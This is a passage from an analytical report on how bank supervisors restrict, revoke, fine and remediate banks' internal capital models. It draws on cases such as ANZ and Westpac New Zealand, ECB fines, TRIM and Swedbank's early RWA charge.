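Banks have shown little interest in using models under the new market risk rules. The Commission describes adoption worldwide as "very limited" but gives no number. Two large banks already subject to the rules, Bank of Montreal and UBS, chose the standardised approach without a supervisor requiring it (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

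One obstacle to modelling is the treatment of risk factors with too few observed prices. A bank can't include such a factor in its main model and must set aside capital for it under a separate stress scenario, or for the largest possible loss if the supervisor finds no scenario acceptable. The output floor also reduces the reward for modelling, because a bank whose large loan book already holds it at the floor saves little or no capital by lowering its market risk figure. In a survey of 31 banks by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and two other industry groups, 17 said that better rules for models would encourage them to use models more, and 11 of those said that the output floor discouraged them (ISDA, 2026). The groups were lobbying for looser rules, so the answers are better evidence of what banks dislike than of what they would do.

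The results of the relief so far support that caution. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that June's temporary measures had done little to encourage modelling in Europe. According to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), risk managers expect even a permanent reform along American lines to increase modelling only slightly, on a limited number of desks.

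The United States has gone furthest to make models attractive. ISDA estimated that US regulators had cut the capital cost of the model approach by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). British regulators have struggled to follow, and market risk specialists think that many small differences together give banks a stronger incentive to use models under the American rules (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*). The UK expects to apply the new standardised approach from 2027 and the new model rules from 2028.

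The EU is still deciding on its permanent rules. An EBA workshop in October discussed changes to the attribution test, and the agency could publish recommendations before the end of the year, according to *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026). The temporary rules cut the main part of the standardised requirement by 10%, which makes the standardised approach more attractive relative to a model. The Commission will probably drop this rebate from the final reforms, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026), which would strengthen the incentive to use models.

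Raiffeisen Bank International, an Austrian bank, chose to move from its own operational risk model to the standardised approach, with its regulators' approval, according to the Risk.net article *RBI reverts to standardised op risk modelling to smooth out charges*. The bank had been setting money aside for legal claims, including those of Polish customers with foreign-currency mortgages, and it wanted a capital charge that reacted less to these provisions. A reversion for this reason deserves suspicion, because a model that responds to legal trouble may be working as intended. But the response can also come too late to be useful, if the charge rises only after the bank has paid for its mistakes.

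For credit risk, the ECB, as supervisor, encourages banks to concentrate their models on strategic portfolios and to switch to the standardised approach where a model covers a small portfolio, has little representative data, takes a lot of work to operate or is expensive to maintain. This is compatible with the rules against cherry-picking because none of these criteria refers to the capital requirement. But a bank with ten small models could follow the advice for the five that produce high capital requirements and keep the other five. The supervisor should therefore look at all of a bank's small models together, not at one request at a time.

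Moving a desk to the standardised approach is also not much of a threat to a bank that has already chosen it for most of its other desks, or whose total capital requirement would stay the same because of the output floor.

### How partial use goes wrong

Cherry-picking is hard for a supervisor to detect because there is often no modelled figure for the loans a bank keeps outside its model. The output floor calculation provides both modelled and standardised figures only where the bank uses a model. For the other loans, the supervisor can compare default rates instead. If loans outside the model default much more often than similar loans inside it, the bank has probably left out the worse ones.

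The second problem is that a bank may be unable to return to its internal model. A credit model needs years of data on defaults and recoveries. If the bank stops collecting them when a portfolio moves to the standardised approach, and its modellers leave, a temporary measure can become permanent by accident. A floor avoids this because the model stays in use. A supervisor that limits the permission instead can require the bank to keep collecting the data. Similarly, the market risk rules require a red desk to keep running its model to produce the results it would need to return to using it for capital.

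Finally, using two methods gives the bank a reason to move positions from one to the other. Suppose a trade needs €4 million of capital on a red desk and would add €1 million to the model's requirement on a green desk. Transferring it saves €3 million of capital without changing the bank's risk. The transfer may not worsen the green desk's test results, because the tests cover the whole desk. If the trade accounts for 5% of the desk's daily gains and losses, the model can value it badly and the correlation will hardly change.

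The Basel rules tightly restrict a related tactic, moving positions between the trading book and the banking book, where banks hold loans and long-term investments. If such a move lowers the capital requirement, the bank must hold the difference as a surcharge. For transfers between desks, the supervisor has to rely more on its control over how the bank defines its desks. It can also watch for transfers shortly before a quarterly test and bar the model from a type of product wherever the bank books it. Likewise, a limitation on lending to property developers should depend on the source of repayment, because a bank could otherwise lend to a developer's parent company and keep using the model.

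## Withdrawing permission altogether

When a supervisor revokes permission for a model, the bank must calculate its capital requirement without it, normally using the standardised approach, or the foundation IRB approach if it has lost only the right to estimate LGD. Supervisors rarely revoke permission, and when they do, the reason isn't always a bad forecast. In 2019 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand revoked a permission held by ANZ New Zealand because the bank had stopped using the approved model more than four years earlier without anyone noticing the breach.

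### When a supervisor may revoke and when it must

In the last step of the Article 101 process, an EU supervisor can limit a bank's permission to the areas that comply or could comply in time. The supervisor must revoke the whole permission only if there are no such areas. In other cases, such as when a bank breaches a limitation or misses the deadline for an obligation, revocation is optional.

The ECB follows the same procedure as for its other decisions on models, so the bank can comment on a draft and the decision takes effect on adoption. The bank then has a month to ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of independent experts, to review the decision, though the panel's opinion does not bind the ECB. The bank can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months. Neither step automatically suspends the decision, so the bank normally has to meet the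 higher requirement in the meantime. The court gives the ECB wide discretion on technical judgements, so a bank is unlikely to win by arguing that its LGD estimates were right. It may do better by arguing that a limitation would have been enough, because EU law requires remedies to be proportionate.

In New Zealand, the permission is part of a bank's conditions of registration (the terms of its licence), which the Reserve Bank can change.

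Revocation also depends on having a usable alternative to the model. *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American banking regulator, describes a proposed standardised approach to market risk as a "credible fallback approach". If the only alternative gave an absurd figure for a complicated trading book, a supervisor would hesitate to impose it, and the bank would know that. In Europe, the output floor has removed a practical difficulty, since banks with models now have to calculate the standardised figure for all their exposures anyway.

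### How ANZ New Zealand lost its operational-risk model

ANZ New Zealand, the country's largest bank and a subsidiary of the Australian bank ANZ, was one of four banks with permission to use internal models. In December 2014, without the Reserve Bank's approval, it stopped running its operational risk model. From then on, according to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance*, it took the model's last result and adjusted it each year for the growth of the business. If that result had been NZ$400 million and the business had grown by 5% a year, the bank would have reported NZ$486 million four years later, regardless of its losses from fraud or failed systems.

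The bank believed the Reserve Bank had approved this method, according to Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019), an independent report the Reserve Bank later ordered. Staff had relied on verbal assurances instead of following the usual procedure for confirming approval. It was also unclear who in the risk teams was responsible.

New Zealand relied heavily on bank directors to catch this kind of mistake, because the Reserve Bank historically did not inspect banks on site. Twice a year, every director had to attest that the bank had complied with its conditions of registration and had adequate systems for controlling its risks. The British attestations cover only a bank's models and come from one or two senior managers. ANZ's directors attested to compliance about eight times while the bank was in breach.

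The bank's own checks gave them no warning, because annual audits of the conditions of registration and a 2018 internal audit of compliance with the capital rules both missed the breach. Deloitte found that the evidence behind the attestation on risk systems consisted largely of statements that nothing had come to a manager's attention. Such a statement can reveal a breach only if somebody has already noticed it. The bank also had no compliance plan that set out what each condition required and how to test it.

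In November 2017 the Reserve Bank wrote to ANZ about weaknesses in its attestation process. In the same month it announced that Westpac New Zealand had been using unapproved models. Deloitte thought these events could have prompted a thorough check of ANZ's models, but ANZ did not carry one out until 2019, after the Reserve Bank had encouraged it to do a full review. ANZ found the breach in April and reported it on the 8th.

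The Reserve Bank of New Zealand revoked ANZ's permission in May, citing the bank's "persistent failure in its controls and attestation process" (*Reserve Bank censures ANZ*). ANZ had to use the standardised approach from March 2019, which raised its minimum capital for operational risk by NZ$277 million, or about 60%, to NZ$760 million. Its CET1 ratio fell by 0.4 percentage points. ANZ accepted the decision.

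The 60% increase is the gap between an old model result, scaled up for growth, and a regulator's formula. Neither is a good forecast of ANZ's own losses, so the increase does not measure the error in ANZ's figure. Even if that figure had been exactly right, ANZ would have been in breach, because its permission covered one particular model and it had stopped using that model. The Reserve Bank did not claim that the bank's losses had exceeded its estimates or that the approved model had been inaccurate.

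In June 2019 the Reserve Bank ordered two independent reports, one on the attestations and one on the bank's compliance with capital rules since it first received permission. Deloitte rated the attestation process three out of five and found complacency, but no sign that anyone had meant to deceive. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *ANZ NZ director attestation review finds marked improvement in governance* (2022) reports that by March 2022 a follow-up review had found that the bank had invested heavily in the process and fixed the problems.

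### Why Westpac New Zealand kept its permission

Westpac's breach looked at least as serious. An independent review found in 2017 that 17 of the 35 models Westpac was using had no approval, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017). Westpac had used another 21 unapproved models at some point since 2008, and it lacked the controls its conditions of registration required.

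The Reserve Bank nevertheless left the permission in place. It raised Westpac's minimum CET1 ratio from 4.5% to 6.5% and its minimum total capital ratio from 8% to 10%, with the usual 2.5% buffer on top. It gave the bank 18 months to fix the problems or risk losing its permission. Westpac also promised to keep its total capital ratio above 15.1% in the meantime.

In the second report on ANZ, published in 2020, Deloitte found that 17 of the bank's 33 models for wholesale loans had no approval, according to the NZ Herald. That was almost the same proportion as at Westpac. But the Reserve Bank neither revoked the permission for those models nor announced an increase in ANZ's minimum ratios. In *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020), the Reserve Bank of New Zealand said it would work with the bank and was confident that ANZ would resolve the matter.

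| | Westpac's credit models, 2017 | ANZ's operational-risk model, 2019 | ANZ's credit models, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 17 of 35 models in use unapproved | Approved model abandoned in 2014 | 17 of 33 wholesale models unapproved |
| How the breach emerged | Independent review ordered by the Reserve Bank | ANZ's own review, which the Reserve Bank had encouraged | Independent review ordered by the Reserve Bank |
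| Response | Minimum ratios up two points, 18 months to repair | Permission revoked | Repair, with the Reserve Bank seeking assurance |

Neither motive nor the length of the breach explains the different outcomes. The Reserve Bank took into account that Westpac had not deliberately tried to reduce its capital, but Deloitte found no deliberate breach at ANZ either, and Westpac's breach went back to 2008. ANZ also reported its operational-risk breach itself, which would normally count in a bank's favour. It had escaped enforcement action over a different capital error a year or so earlier partly because it had been open with the Reserve Bank about it.

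ANZ's breach did come after the public warning of the Westpac case, and its directors had kept attesting to compliance. That may have made the Reserve Bank less patient in 2019, but it would also have been a reason to be severe in 2020, when the unapproved credit models came to light.

The effect revocation would have had in each case is a better explanation. ANZ no longer had an operational-risk model to repair. The Reserve Bank was also consulting on a proposal to move every bank to a standardised approach for operational risk, and it announced the revocation on the last day for submissions, as Vaughan reported in *RBNZ revokes ANZ NZ's accreditation to model its own capital requirements*. ANZ therefore lost a permission it was not using and would probably have lost soon anyway.

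Withdrawing permission for a big bank's credit models would clearly have been a much larger step, because those models mattered far more to the banks. In early 2019 ANZ needed just over half as much capital for each $100 of mortgages as Kiwibank, a smaller rival on the standardised approach, though some of that gap may have come from differences between their borrowers.

Westpac's capital increase was a more expensive remedy than ANZ's revocation, although it sounds milder. ANZ had total capital of NZ$12.46 billion in March 2019, which it said was almost NZ$3.5 billion more than it needed. If its requirement was 10.5% of RWA, the usual minimum plus the buffer, its RWA were about NZ$85 billion. Westpac's two-point increase would have required a bank of that size to hold another NZ$1.7 billion, six times the increase that followed ANZ's revocation. However, Westpac's increase was temporary,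 and it applied to the whole bank because the faults in its controls affected the whole bank.

### Why revocation is rare

The ECB let banks keep their models even after TRIM. Several explanations for this kind of restraint are plausible, but some are more convincing than others.

The increase in required capital is a serious obstacle to withdrawal when a model covers a large loan book. The bank in the earlier examples has CET1 of €11.2 billion and RWA of €80 billion, which would be €115 billion under the standardised approach. If it lost every permission at once, its CET1 ratio would fall from 14.0% to 9.7%. That would leave it about €2 billion short of the 11.5% it needs, and it would have to raise capital or cut lending quickly. But the increase does not explain why a supervisor would spare a small model. For example, ANZ's surplus was more than twelve times the increase in its requirement.

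The output floor is gradually making the jump smaller. Once it reaches 72.5%, losing every model can raise a bank's RWA by at most 38%, since 1 ÷ 0.725 is 1.38. At this year's floor of 55%, the maximum is 82%. The EU's transitional concessions lower the floor for some loans, which allows a somewhat larger jump. As the floor rises, revoking permission should become easier, but it will also deter banks less.

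A second objection to revocation is that it takes away the bank's reason to repair its model. Westpac's case fits this argument. The bank spent two years rebuilding its controls, developed new credit models and kept its permission, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process* (2019). The Reserve Bank lifted the higher minimum capital requirement on 31 December 2019. The threat of losing its permission is a more likely explanation for Westpac's repairs than the higher minimum, which Westpac New Zealand (2017) stated its existing capital already covered. That threat could work only while Westpac still had the permission.

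Revoking one permission need not weaken a bank's motive to improve if it has other permissions to lose. ANZ lost its operational-risk permission but still repaired the controls that had failed. It had other reasons to do so, since it kept permission for its credit models and the Reserve Bank had demanded independent confirmation that it had carried out Deloitte's recommendations. A bank that loses all its permissions has much less reason to maintain good models, though it still needs good controls.

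Supervisors may also worry about how investors and depositors will react. When the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2019) announced the two reports on ANZ, it described the bank as sound and well capitalised, which suggests that it had this risk in mind. But ANZ had so much spare capital that its case is weak evidence about market reactions in general. The fall in the reported CET1 ratio also doesn't explain why a supervisor would choose a floor at the standardised level over revocation, because both can cut the ratio by the same amount. However, investors may see a floor as a technical correction and revocation as a judgement on the bank's management.

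A supervisor may be reluctant to revoke permission for an inaccurate model because doing so invites questions about why it approved the model. The Reserve Bank had reason to be sensitive about its oversight. According to Vaughan, the International Monetary Fund had urged it to test directors' attestations more rigorously, and a review it commissioned from Deloitte in 2017 called for a more prescriptive approach. It released that review only after a journalist complained to the Ombudsman. Revoking ANZ's permission was less embarrassing than it might have been, because the bank had departed from the approved model and the model itself was not at fault. However, the Reserve Bank had failed to notice the departure for more than four years.

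TRIM partly tests this explanation. National supervisors had approved many of the models before the ECB took over supervision in 2014, so the ECB had less of its own reputation to defend, but it still chose limitations and obligations. A supervisor that approved a model may be slower to find its faults, but the ECB's choice suggests that past approval is not the main reason revocation is rare. The jump in capital requirements and the availability of milder remedies explain more.

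### Fines for using a model outside its permission

A fine punishes a bank for a past breach, while withdrawing permission changes how the bank calculates its capital from then on. A supervisor can fine a bank without withdrawing its permission, as the ECB has recently done several times.

In the clearest case, Bank of America's subsidiary BofA Securities Europe used its market risk model for options on government bonds between 2022 and 2024, although it knew that its permission did not cover them. It understated its RWA for six reporting periods in a row. The ECB (2026) classified the breach as severe, the middle of its five categories, and fined the bank €6.2 million. According to *RWA accuracy*, by the accountants Lagan, Pithia and Young, the scope for leniency was limited because the bank had not identified the problem itself.

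It is unclear whether the fine exceeded what the bank gained, because the ECB's announcement did not include the size of the understatement. For a rough break-even point, suppose capital costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than its other funding. Over six quarters, €6.2 million is the extra cost of about €52 million of capital, which supports RWA of roughly €650 million at 8%. If the bank had understated its RWA by more than that on average, it would have saved more than the fine. Banks are also deterred by the publicity and by the risk of losing the ECB's trust when they next apply for a model change.

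Banque Internationale à Luxembourg committed nearly the opposite breach. It had approved models for calculating expected loss but intentionally did not use them, which overstated its capital for three quarters. The ECB (2026) fined it €3.255 million. ANZ lost its permission after unintentionally failing to use an approved model for much longer. The outcomes differed partly because the legal systems differ, but also because the supervisors needed to achieve different things. The Luxembourg bank had working models and could go back to using them.

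The ECB also fines banks for internal model breaches, including delays in introducing approved changes. Belfius, a Belgian bank, applied in June 2021 to change its outdated models and received permission, but it missed the January 2024 deadline to introduce the new ones and submit an audit report on them. It paid €6.94 million, according to Finadium's *ECB fines Belgian bank €6.9mn for internal models breach*. Three Baltic banks in the SEB group paid a total of €1.24 million because some of their models lacked a sufficient margin of conservatism for 26 months, as Finadium reported in *ECB fines SEB Baltics €1.2mn for internal models breach*.

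Intent does not seem to determine the size of a fine. Lagan and colleagues compare the BofA case with that of another banking subsidiary, which paid €12.18 million for two reporting errors that the ECB attributed to serious negligence. The second bank had put loans in the wrong classes and left some derivatives out of its calculations, but had not used a model without permission. It had reported the errors itself, but one had lasted 15 quarters and the other 21.

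Supervisors impose penalties much more readily than they revoke permissions. The ECB reports that it and national authorities completed 245 sanctioning proceedings against banks in 2025, of which 219 ended in a penalty. These proceedings covered all kinds of banking rules, so only a small part will have concerned models. A fine is easier to impose partly because it does not change the bank's future capital requirement. For the same reason, it cannot protect creditors from a bad model, so a supervisor that finds one still has to impose a limitation or a floor, or revoke permission.

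### Withdrawing a type of model from every bank

Regulators can also take a type of model away from all banks at once, as the Basel Committee did with operational risk. Under the second Basel accord, a bank with permission could estimate the operational loss that it should exceed only once in a thousand years, using as little as five years of its own loss data. Banks supplemented these data with other banks' losses and hypothetical scenarios, but nobody could check the result against experience. Better validators or documentation could not have solved this. Withdrawing permission may remove a bank's incentive to repair its model, but that matters much less when no bank can show that its model works.

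For credit risk, the committee restricted models less than it first planned. In March 2016 it proposed banning the IRB approach for shares and for loans to banks, other financial institutions and companies with assets of more than €50 billion, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling*. The final standard of 2017 banned models for shares, but banned only the advanced version of IRB for loans to financial institutions and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million. TRIM's findings on LGD for large companies later supported this distinction.

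A general withdrawal avoids singling out a bank or embarrassing the supervisor that approved its model. It also treats competitors equally, which matters to banks that would otherwise lose business to a rival with a permitted model. But banks with good models lose permission to use them too, along with part of the reward for investing in risk management. A general withdrawal is also slower than revoking one bank's permission. The Reserve Bank revoked ANZ's permission within two months of learning about the breach, whereas American regulators are still working on their version of the 2017 standard.

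The American proposal of March 2026 would go further than Basel by ending the use of credit models to set capital at the largest banks. These banks currently calculate their capital ratios both with models and with the standardised approach, and the lower ratio binds, so models cannot take their requirement below the standardised figure. American banks therefore have less to lose than European ones. The law firm Orrick (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the two calculations with a single "expanded risk-based approach" for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. The proposal would also base the charge for operational risk on a bank's volume of business.

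Withdrawing models need not raise capital requirements. The regulators expect their proposals to reduce requirements modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones, according to the OCC's *News Release 2026-16* (2026). The effect depends on how strict the standardised approach is, which regulators can change at the same time. A 2023 American proposal would also have ended credit models but would have raised requirements substantially. Regulators withdrew it in the March package, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Regulators with quite different views on how much capital banks need have therefore agreed that credit models should not determine the amount.

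The consultation closed on 18 June. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the central bank should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The proposal set no date for banks to comply, which made it hard for risk managers to secure money and staff for the change, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026).

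## What happens after a remedy is imposed

Supervisors intend most of their measures against weak models to be temporary. A limitation on a euro area bank's credit model ends when the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has made the required repairs, which can take years. In Sweden, almost four years passed between Swedbank's first charge for repairing its credit models and its announcement that supervisors had approved them.

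### From the decision to the written confirmation

After the ECB decides on a model, the bank must send it an action plan by a set date, explaining how it will make each correction. The bank's joint supervisory team assesses the plan and monitors the work until it is complete. According to the ECB, the team can set interim deadlines for progress updates. At the final deadline, the ECB can close the case, or it can ask for more information and have the bank adjust the plan.

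In TRIM, the ECB wanted every limitation to state explicitly when it would end. It usually tied the limitation to one or more obligations with the same or a similar deadline, and kept it in force, even past the deadline, until it had confirmed in writing that the bank had met them. A bank that finished on time therefore had to keep applying any multiplier while supervisors checked its evidence. If a new assessment finds new faults, the ECB can replace the old limitation with a new one.

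A bank that has fixed four of the five faults behind a limitation may get no relief until it has fixed the last. The ECB's method for market risk multipliers is more gradual, because the addition depends on the number and severity of the findings the bank has not yet repaired. For a bank with an average VaR of €40 million and an average stressed VaR of €90 million, adding 0.6 to both multipliers raises the capital requirement by €78 million. If repairing half of the findings halved the addition, the requirement would fall by €39 million before the bank had repaired the rest. The ECB has not published the scale, so the actual reduction could be larger or smaller, but the bank has a reason to repair the severe findings first.

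### Extensions and missed deadlines

A bank that expects to miss a deadline can ask for more time. The ECB's decision *on delegation of the power to adopt decisions on internal models* (2021) lets heads of ECB units grant an extension themselves if it meets two main tests:

- The bank asks at least 30 days before the deadline.
- The extension is no longer than the original period, and no longer than 12 months.

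A nine-month obligation can be extended to 18 months, and an 18-month obligation to 30, without a decision by the Supervisory Board. The board and the Governing Council must approve a longer extension, a second extension or any change to what the bank must do. They also decide on any extension for a bank that has the worst governance score, has had early intervention measures in the past three years, or has a CET1 ratio less than one percentage point above the level its supervisor expects.

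Unit heads must consider whether the extension is reasonable and whether it would jeopardise the original measure. They cannot refuse a request themselves, because refusals also go to the board. This protects banks from a hasty refusal, but it makes granting a request less work than refusing one. That difference probably matters to supervisors, given that about 12,000 remedial measures of all kinds were outstanding at the end of 2025.

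If the bank misses the deadline, the ECB can enforce its measures, fine the bank or reconsider the permission. It fined Belfius for introducing approved models late, but supervisors rarely revoke a permission. Until the ECB acts, the only pressure on the bank is the cost of the limitation, which can be small. In the earlier example of €10 billion of small-business loans, the LGD multiplier of 1.1 kept RWA €200 million higher than they would be after the repair. At 8%, that requires €16 million of capital. If capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than its other funding, a year's delay costs it about €1.3 million, and rebuilding the loss data could easily cost more.

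A supervisor could make delay more expensive by raising the multiplier at the deadline. In the example, raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 would add €500 million to RWA and bring the annual cost of delay to about €4.5 million. The original multiplier corrected an estimated error, but the increase would punish lateness, so the supervisor would have to show that it was proportionate. That is easier if the long delay has made the supervisor less confident in the original estimate.

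### Why temporary measures last

Until October 2026, a bank normally had to go through an on-site investigation, the same process that had produced the original findings, before it could use a repaired model.

Supervisors did not have enough inspectors for this work even before TRIM. During the project they filled the gap with consultants and staff borrowed from other kinds of inspection. The extra staff found thousands of faults, and banks requested approval for the repairs in 2020 and 2021, when they also had to rework their models to meet new EBA standards. The repairs lengthened the queue for approval, which banks needed to complete TRIM's remedies.

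In 2025 the ECB conducted 74 on-site investigations of internal models (77 by the count of new investigations in its annual report). At 74 a year, repeating TRIM's 200 investigations would take almost three years, even if inspectors did nothing else.

A limitation can last two years even if there is no queue for inspections and nobody is late. Suppose a bank takes 15 months to rebuild its model after a limitation is imposed. It then applies for approval, and inspectors start at once and take 33 weeks, the average in 2025. Nearly 23 months have passed before the ECB starts drafting its decision, and the bank then has at least two weeks to comment.

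The ECB first tried to manage demand by encouraging banks to combine TRIM repairs with the changes for the EBA, developing lighter forms of investigation, and supporting banks that wanted fewer models. The fast approval process introduced in October goes further, but it has a floor, so a bank whose repair would lower its risk weights still has to wait for an inspection to get most of the benefit.

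British banks have had long waits too. In a survey described in a May 2026 article published by UK Finance, the banking trade association, 78% of respondents reported that approval of an IRB model took more than 18 months, and a third had waited more than two years for feedback from the regulator. The sample was small, and the percentages are consistent with as few as nine respondents. The article's author works for the accountants Grant Thornton, which advises banks on models, and the answers predate most of the experience with the PRA's faster process. The survey is evidence that long waits happened, but weak evidence of how common they were.

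### Swedbank's early charge

A bank has less to gain from delaying model repairs if it takes the expected increase in risk-weighted assets (RWA) immediately. Swedbank did this in the fourth quarter of 2022, adding SEK 35.8 billion to its RWA ahead of repairs that regulators had ordered to its credit models, according to the Risk.net article *Swedbank takes $3.47bn RWA hit from credit model overhaul*. RWA rose by about 5%, to SEK 809.4 billion, and the CET1 ratio fell by roughly 0.9 percentage points. Swedbank made the addition under Article 3 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which allows banks to hold more capital than the rules require.

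Once a bank has taken the charge, it no longer saves capital by postponing the repair. Investors also learn the likely cost early. But the bank estimates that cost itself, with the same staff and data whose shortcomings made the repair necessary, so the supervisor still has to check the amount.

In September 2023 Finansinspektionen (FI), the Swedish supervisor, raised Swedbank's Pillar 2 requirement by 0.40 percentage points, mainly through a temporary add-on for the continuing review of the models. Swedbank said that reducing its voluntary amount would partly offset the add-on, and that its requirement in kronor would change little. The voluntary amount and the add-on covered much of the same risk, so reducing one as the other took effect avoided some double counting.

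By the end of 2025 the voluntary amount had fallen to SEK 6.6 billion, less than a fifth of the original, according to Swedbank's *Risk Management and Capital Adequacy Report*. The Pillar 2 requirement fell from 2.79% to 2.16% of RWA that autumn. Pillar 2 also covers other risks, so model repairs may explain only part of the fall.

Capital requirements do not always give a bank a reason to hurry a repair. According to the same accounts, floors under the risk weights of property loans, which apply to every Swedish bank with models, added SEK 198.9 billion to Swedbank's RWA. If a repair raises the modelled weight of a mortgage but leaves it below the floor, the top-up shrinks by the same amount and total RWA do not change. For those loans, the requirement is the same whether the bank finishes the repair or delays it, so the pressure to finish has to come from the deadline.

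The ECB also supervises Swedbank's subsidiaries in the Baltic countries. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the ECB had found significant deficiencies in the Baltic risk models of Swedbank and SEB. The blog post *ECB betydande brister i riskmodellerna hos SEB och Swedbank* (englundmacro, 2025) reproduced the story. Both banks had committed to short-term and longer-term measures. In October 2026 Swedbank (2026) announced that its credit risk models in Sweden and the Baltics had received approvals, but did not give the effect on capital.

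A week earlier, FI had done the opposite with SEB, temporarily raising the bank's capital requirement after finding that the deficiencies in its credit models were more extensive than previously known, according to Sweden Herald's *FI Raises Capital Requirements for SEB* (2026). FI said that the requirement might not reflect the bank's risk and that, while the deficiencies remained, the bank might have "an unfair advantage that could distort competition".

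A rough calculation shows how large that advantage can be. Suppose a model understates the risk weight of a company loan by ten percentage points. At the end of 2025 Swedbank had to hold capital of about 18.5% of its RWA, so the error would reduce its required capital by about SEK 1.85 for every SEK 100 lent. If capital costs eight percentage points more than other funding, the bank can charge about 0.15 percentage points less interest than a competitor with an accurate model and earn the same profit. A long queue for model repairs therefore also disadvantages the bank's competitors, unless an add-on covers the missing capital.

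From 31 December 2026, FI plans to deliver such add-ons mainly by raising RWA. Finansinspektionen's *Capital requirements for Swedish banks, second quarter 2026* (2026) explains that FI has mostly used Pillar 2 to deal with faulty models, while other EU supervisors have mostly raised RWA. Swedish banks' capital ratios and required ratios have therefore both looked higher than they would have elsewhere in the EU. FI expects the total requirement in kronor to stay largely unchanged if its view of a bank's faults has not changed.

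Whether that expectation holds depends on how FI converts the old add-ons. Suppose Swedbank had a Pillar 2 add-on for its models equal to 0.5% of its SEK 976 billion of RWA, or SEK 4.9 billion.

| Conversion | Extra RWA | Extra requirement | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 2 add-on, as now | None | SEK 4.9 billion | 17.4% |
| Divide by the 8% minimum | SEK 61 billion | SEK 11.3 billion | 16.4% |
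| Divide by the full 18.5% requirement | SEK 26 billion | SEK 4.9 billion | 16.9% |

Only the last conversion leaves the requirement unchanged, because the bank must also hold capital for buffers and the rest of its Pillar 2 requirement against any extra RWA. Even then, the reported CET1 ratio would drop by half a percentage point on 31 December with no change in the bank's loans, capital or models. Analysts comparing Swedish banks' ratios before and after that date will need to adjust for this.

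### Did TRIM make banks' estimates more alike?

The ECB tried to measure whether its limitations reduced unjustified differences between banks' estimates. It took the average LGDs that banks had reported to the EBA for the end of 2019, for loans to large companies and to financial institutions, and recalculated them as if the TRIM limitations applied and nothing else changed. The spread between banks narrowed considerably, especially for unsecured loans, where differences in collateral cannot explain the variation.

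This is a simulation, not a record of what banks later reported. It covers only these loans because the ECB could not cleanly match its investigations with the EBA's data for any others. The ECB also assumed that the foundation floors had no effect on secured loans.

For unsecured loans under a foundation floor, much of the convergence was arithmetic, because the ECB set their average LGD at 45%. If three banks had unsecured LGDs of 20%, 35% and 50%, a 45% floor would raise the first two to 45% and narrow the gap between the highest and the lowest from 30 points to five. The gap would narrow by the same amount even if the first bank's 20% had been correct.

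A better test is whether the estimates stay close together after banks have repaired their models and the ECB has lifted the floors. The EBA's latest comparison found that the spread of LGDs had barely changed since 2015. It covers more banks and more kinds of loan than the ECB's simulation, so both results can be right. But if repairs had greatly improved LGD models, the spread should have narrowed somewhat by now.

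TRIM's effect on model quality is also hard to isolate because banks combined its repairs with routine maintenance and the changes for the EBA, and their loan books changed over the year or more that the work took. The ECB warned that these effects might be difficult to separate even afterwards. Some of the effect also came before any decision, because banks started improving models when they knew that inspectors were coming, and some asked to give up models and return to simpler approaches. The ECB (2025) reported that some banks had already significantly simplified their collections of models by August 2025.

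### Evidence on how banks respond

Academic research shows more clearly why banks need checking than which remedies work. Behn and colleagues compared German banks and found lower PDs where the estimates counted towards capital. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) is a close American counterpart that used large syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company under one agreement. Each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk, so a persistent gap between two banks' estimates must come from the banks.

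Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that differences in modelling traditions between banks explain it. Across a portfolio, the differences in PD reached one percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%. Most banks' gains would have been smaller. The interest rates that low-capital banks charged also matched their own risk estimates less closely, which suggests that their lending staff relied on something else.

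Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found a similar pattern in trading books in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. They followed large North American and European banks from 2002 to 2012 and counted the days on which losses exceeded the bank's own VaR. An accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.6 such days a quarter. When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had more than one extra such day in the next quarter. Banks understated risk most when the financial system was under stress and when they had large trading operations.

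Unexpectedly volatile markets would also produce more of these days and could reduce a bank's equity at the same time. To account for this, the study used a threshold in the Basel rules at which the benefit of underreporting jumps. The pattern held there too, which supports the view that banks underreported to save capital.

Both studies imply that supervisors should examine a bank's models most closely when the bank is short of capital. That is also when an add-on is hardest to impose, because the bank may be unable to meet it without cutting its lending. But if the supervisor waits for the bank to recover before correcting the models, they stay uncorrected while their estimates are least reliable.

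The backtesting multiplier for VaR, the most mechanical graduated remedy in banking, does little to deter a bank that has already reached the maximum. Under the older market risk rules, a bank with a multiplier of 3 cuts its capital requirement by €3 million if it understates its VaR by €1 million. After ten or more days in a year on which losses exceed VaR, the multiplier reaches its maximum of 4, so the same understatement cuts the requirement by €4 million, and further such days add no penalty. Penalties that rise in steps work mainly by deterring a bank from reaching the next step, so they need to be backed by inspections and the threat of revocation.

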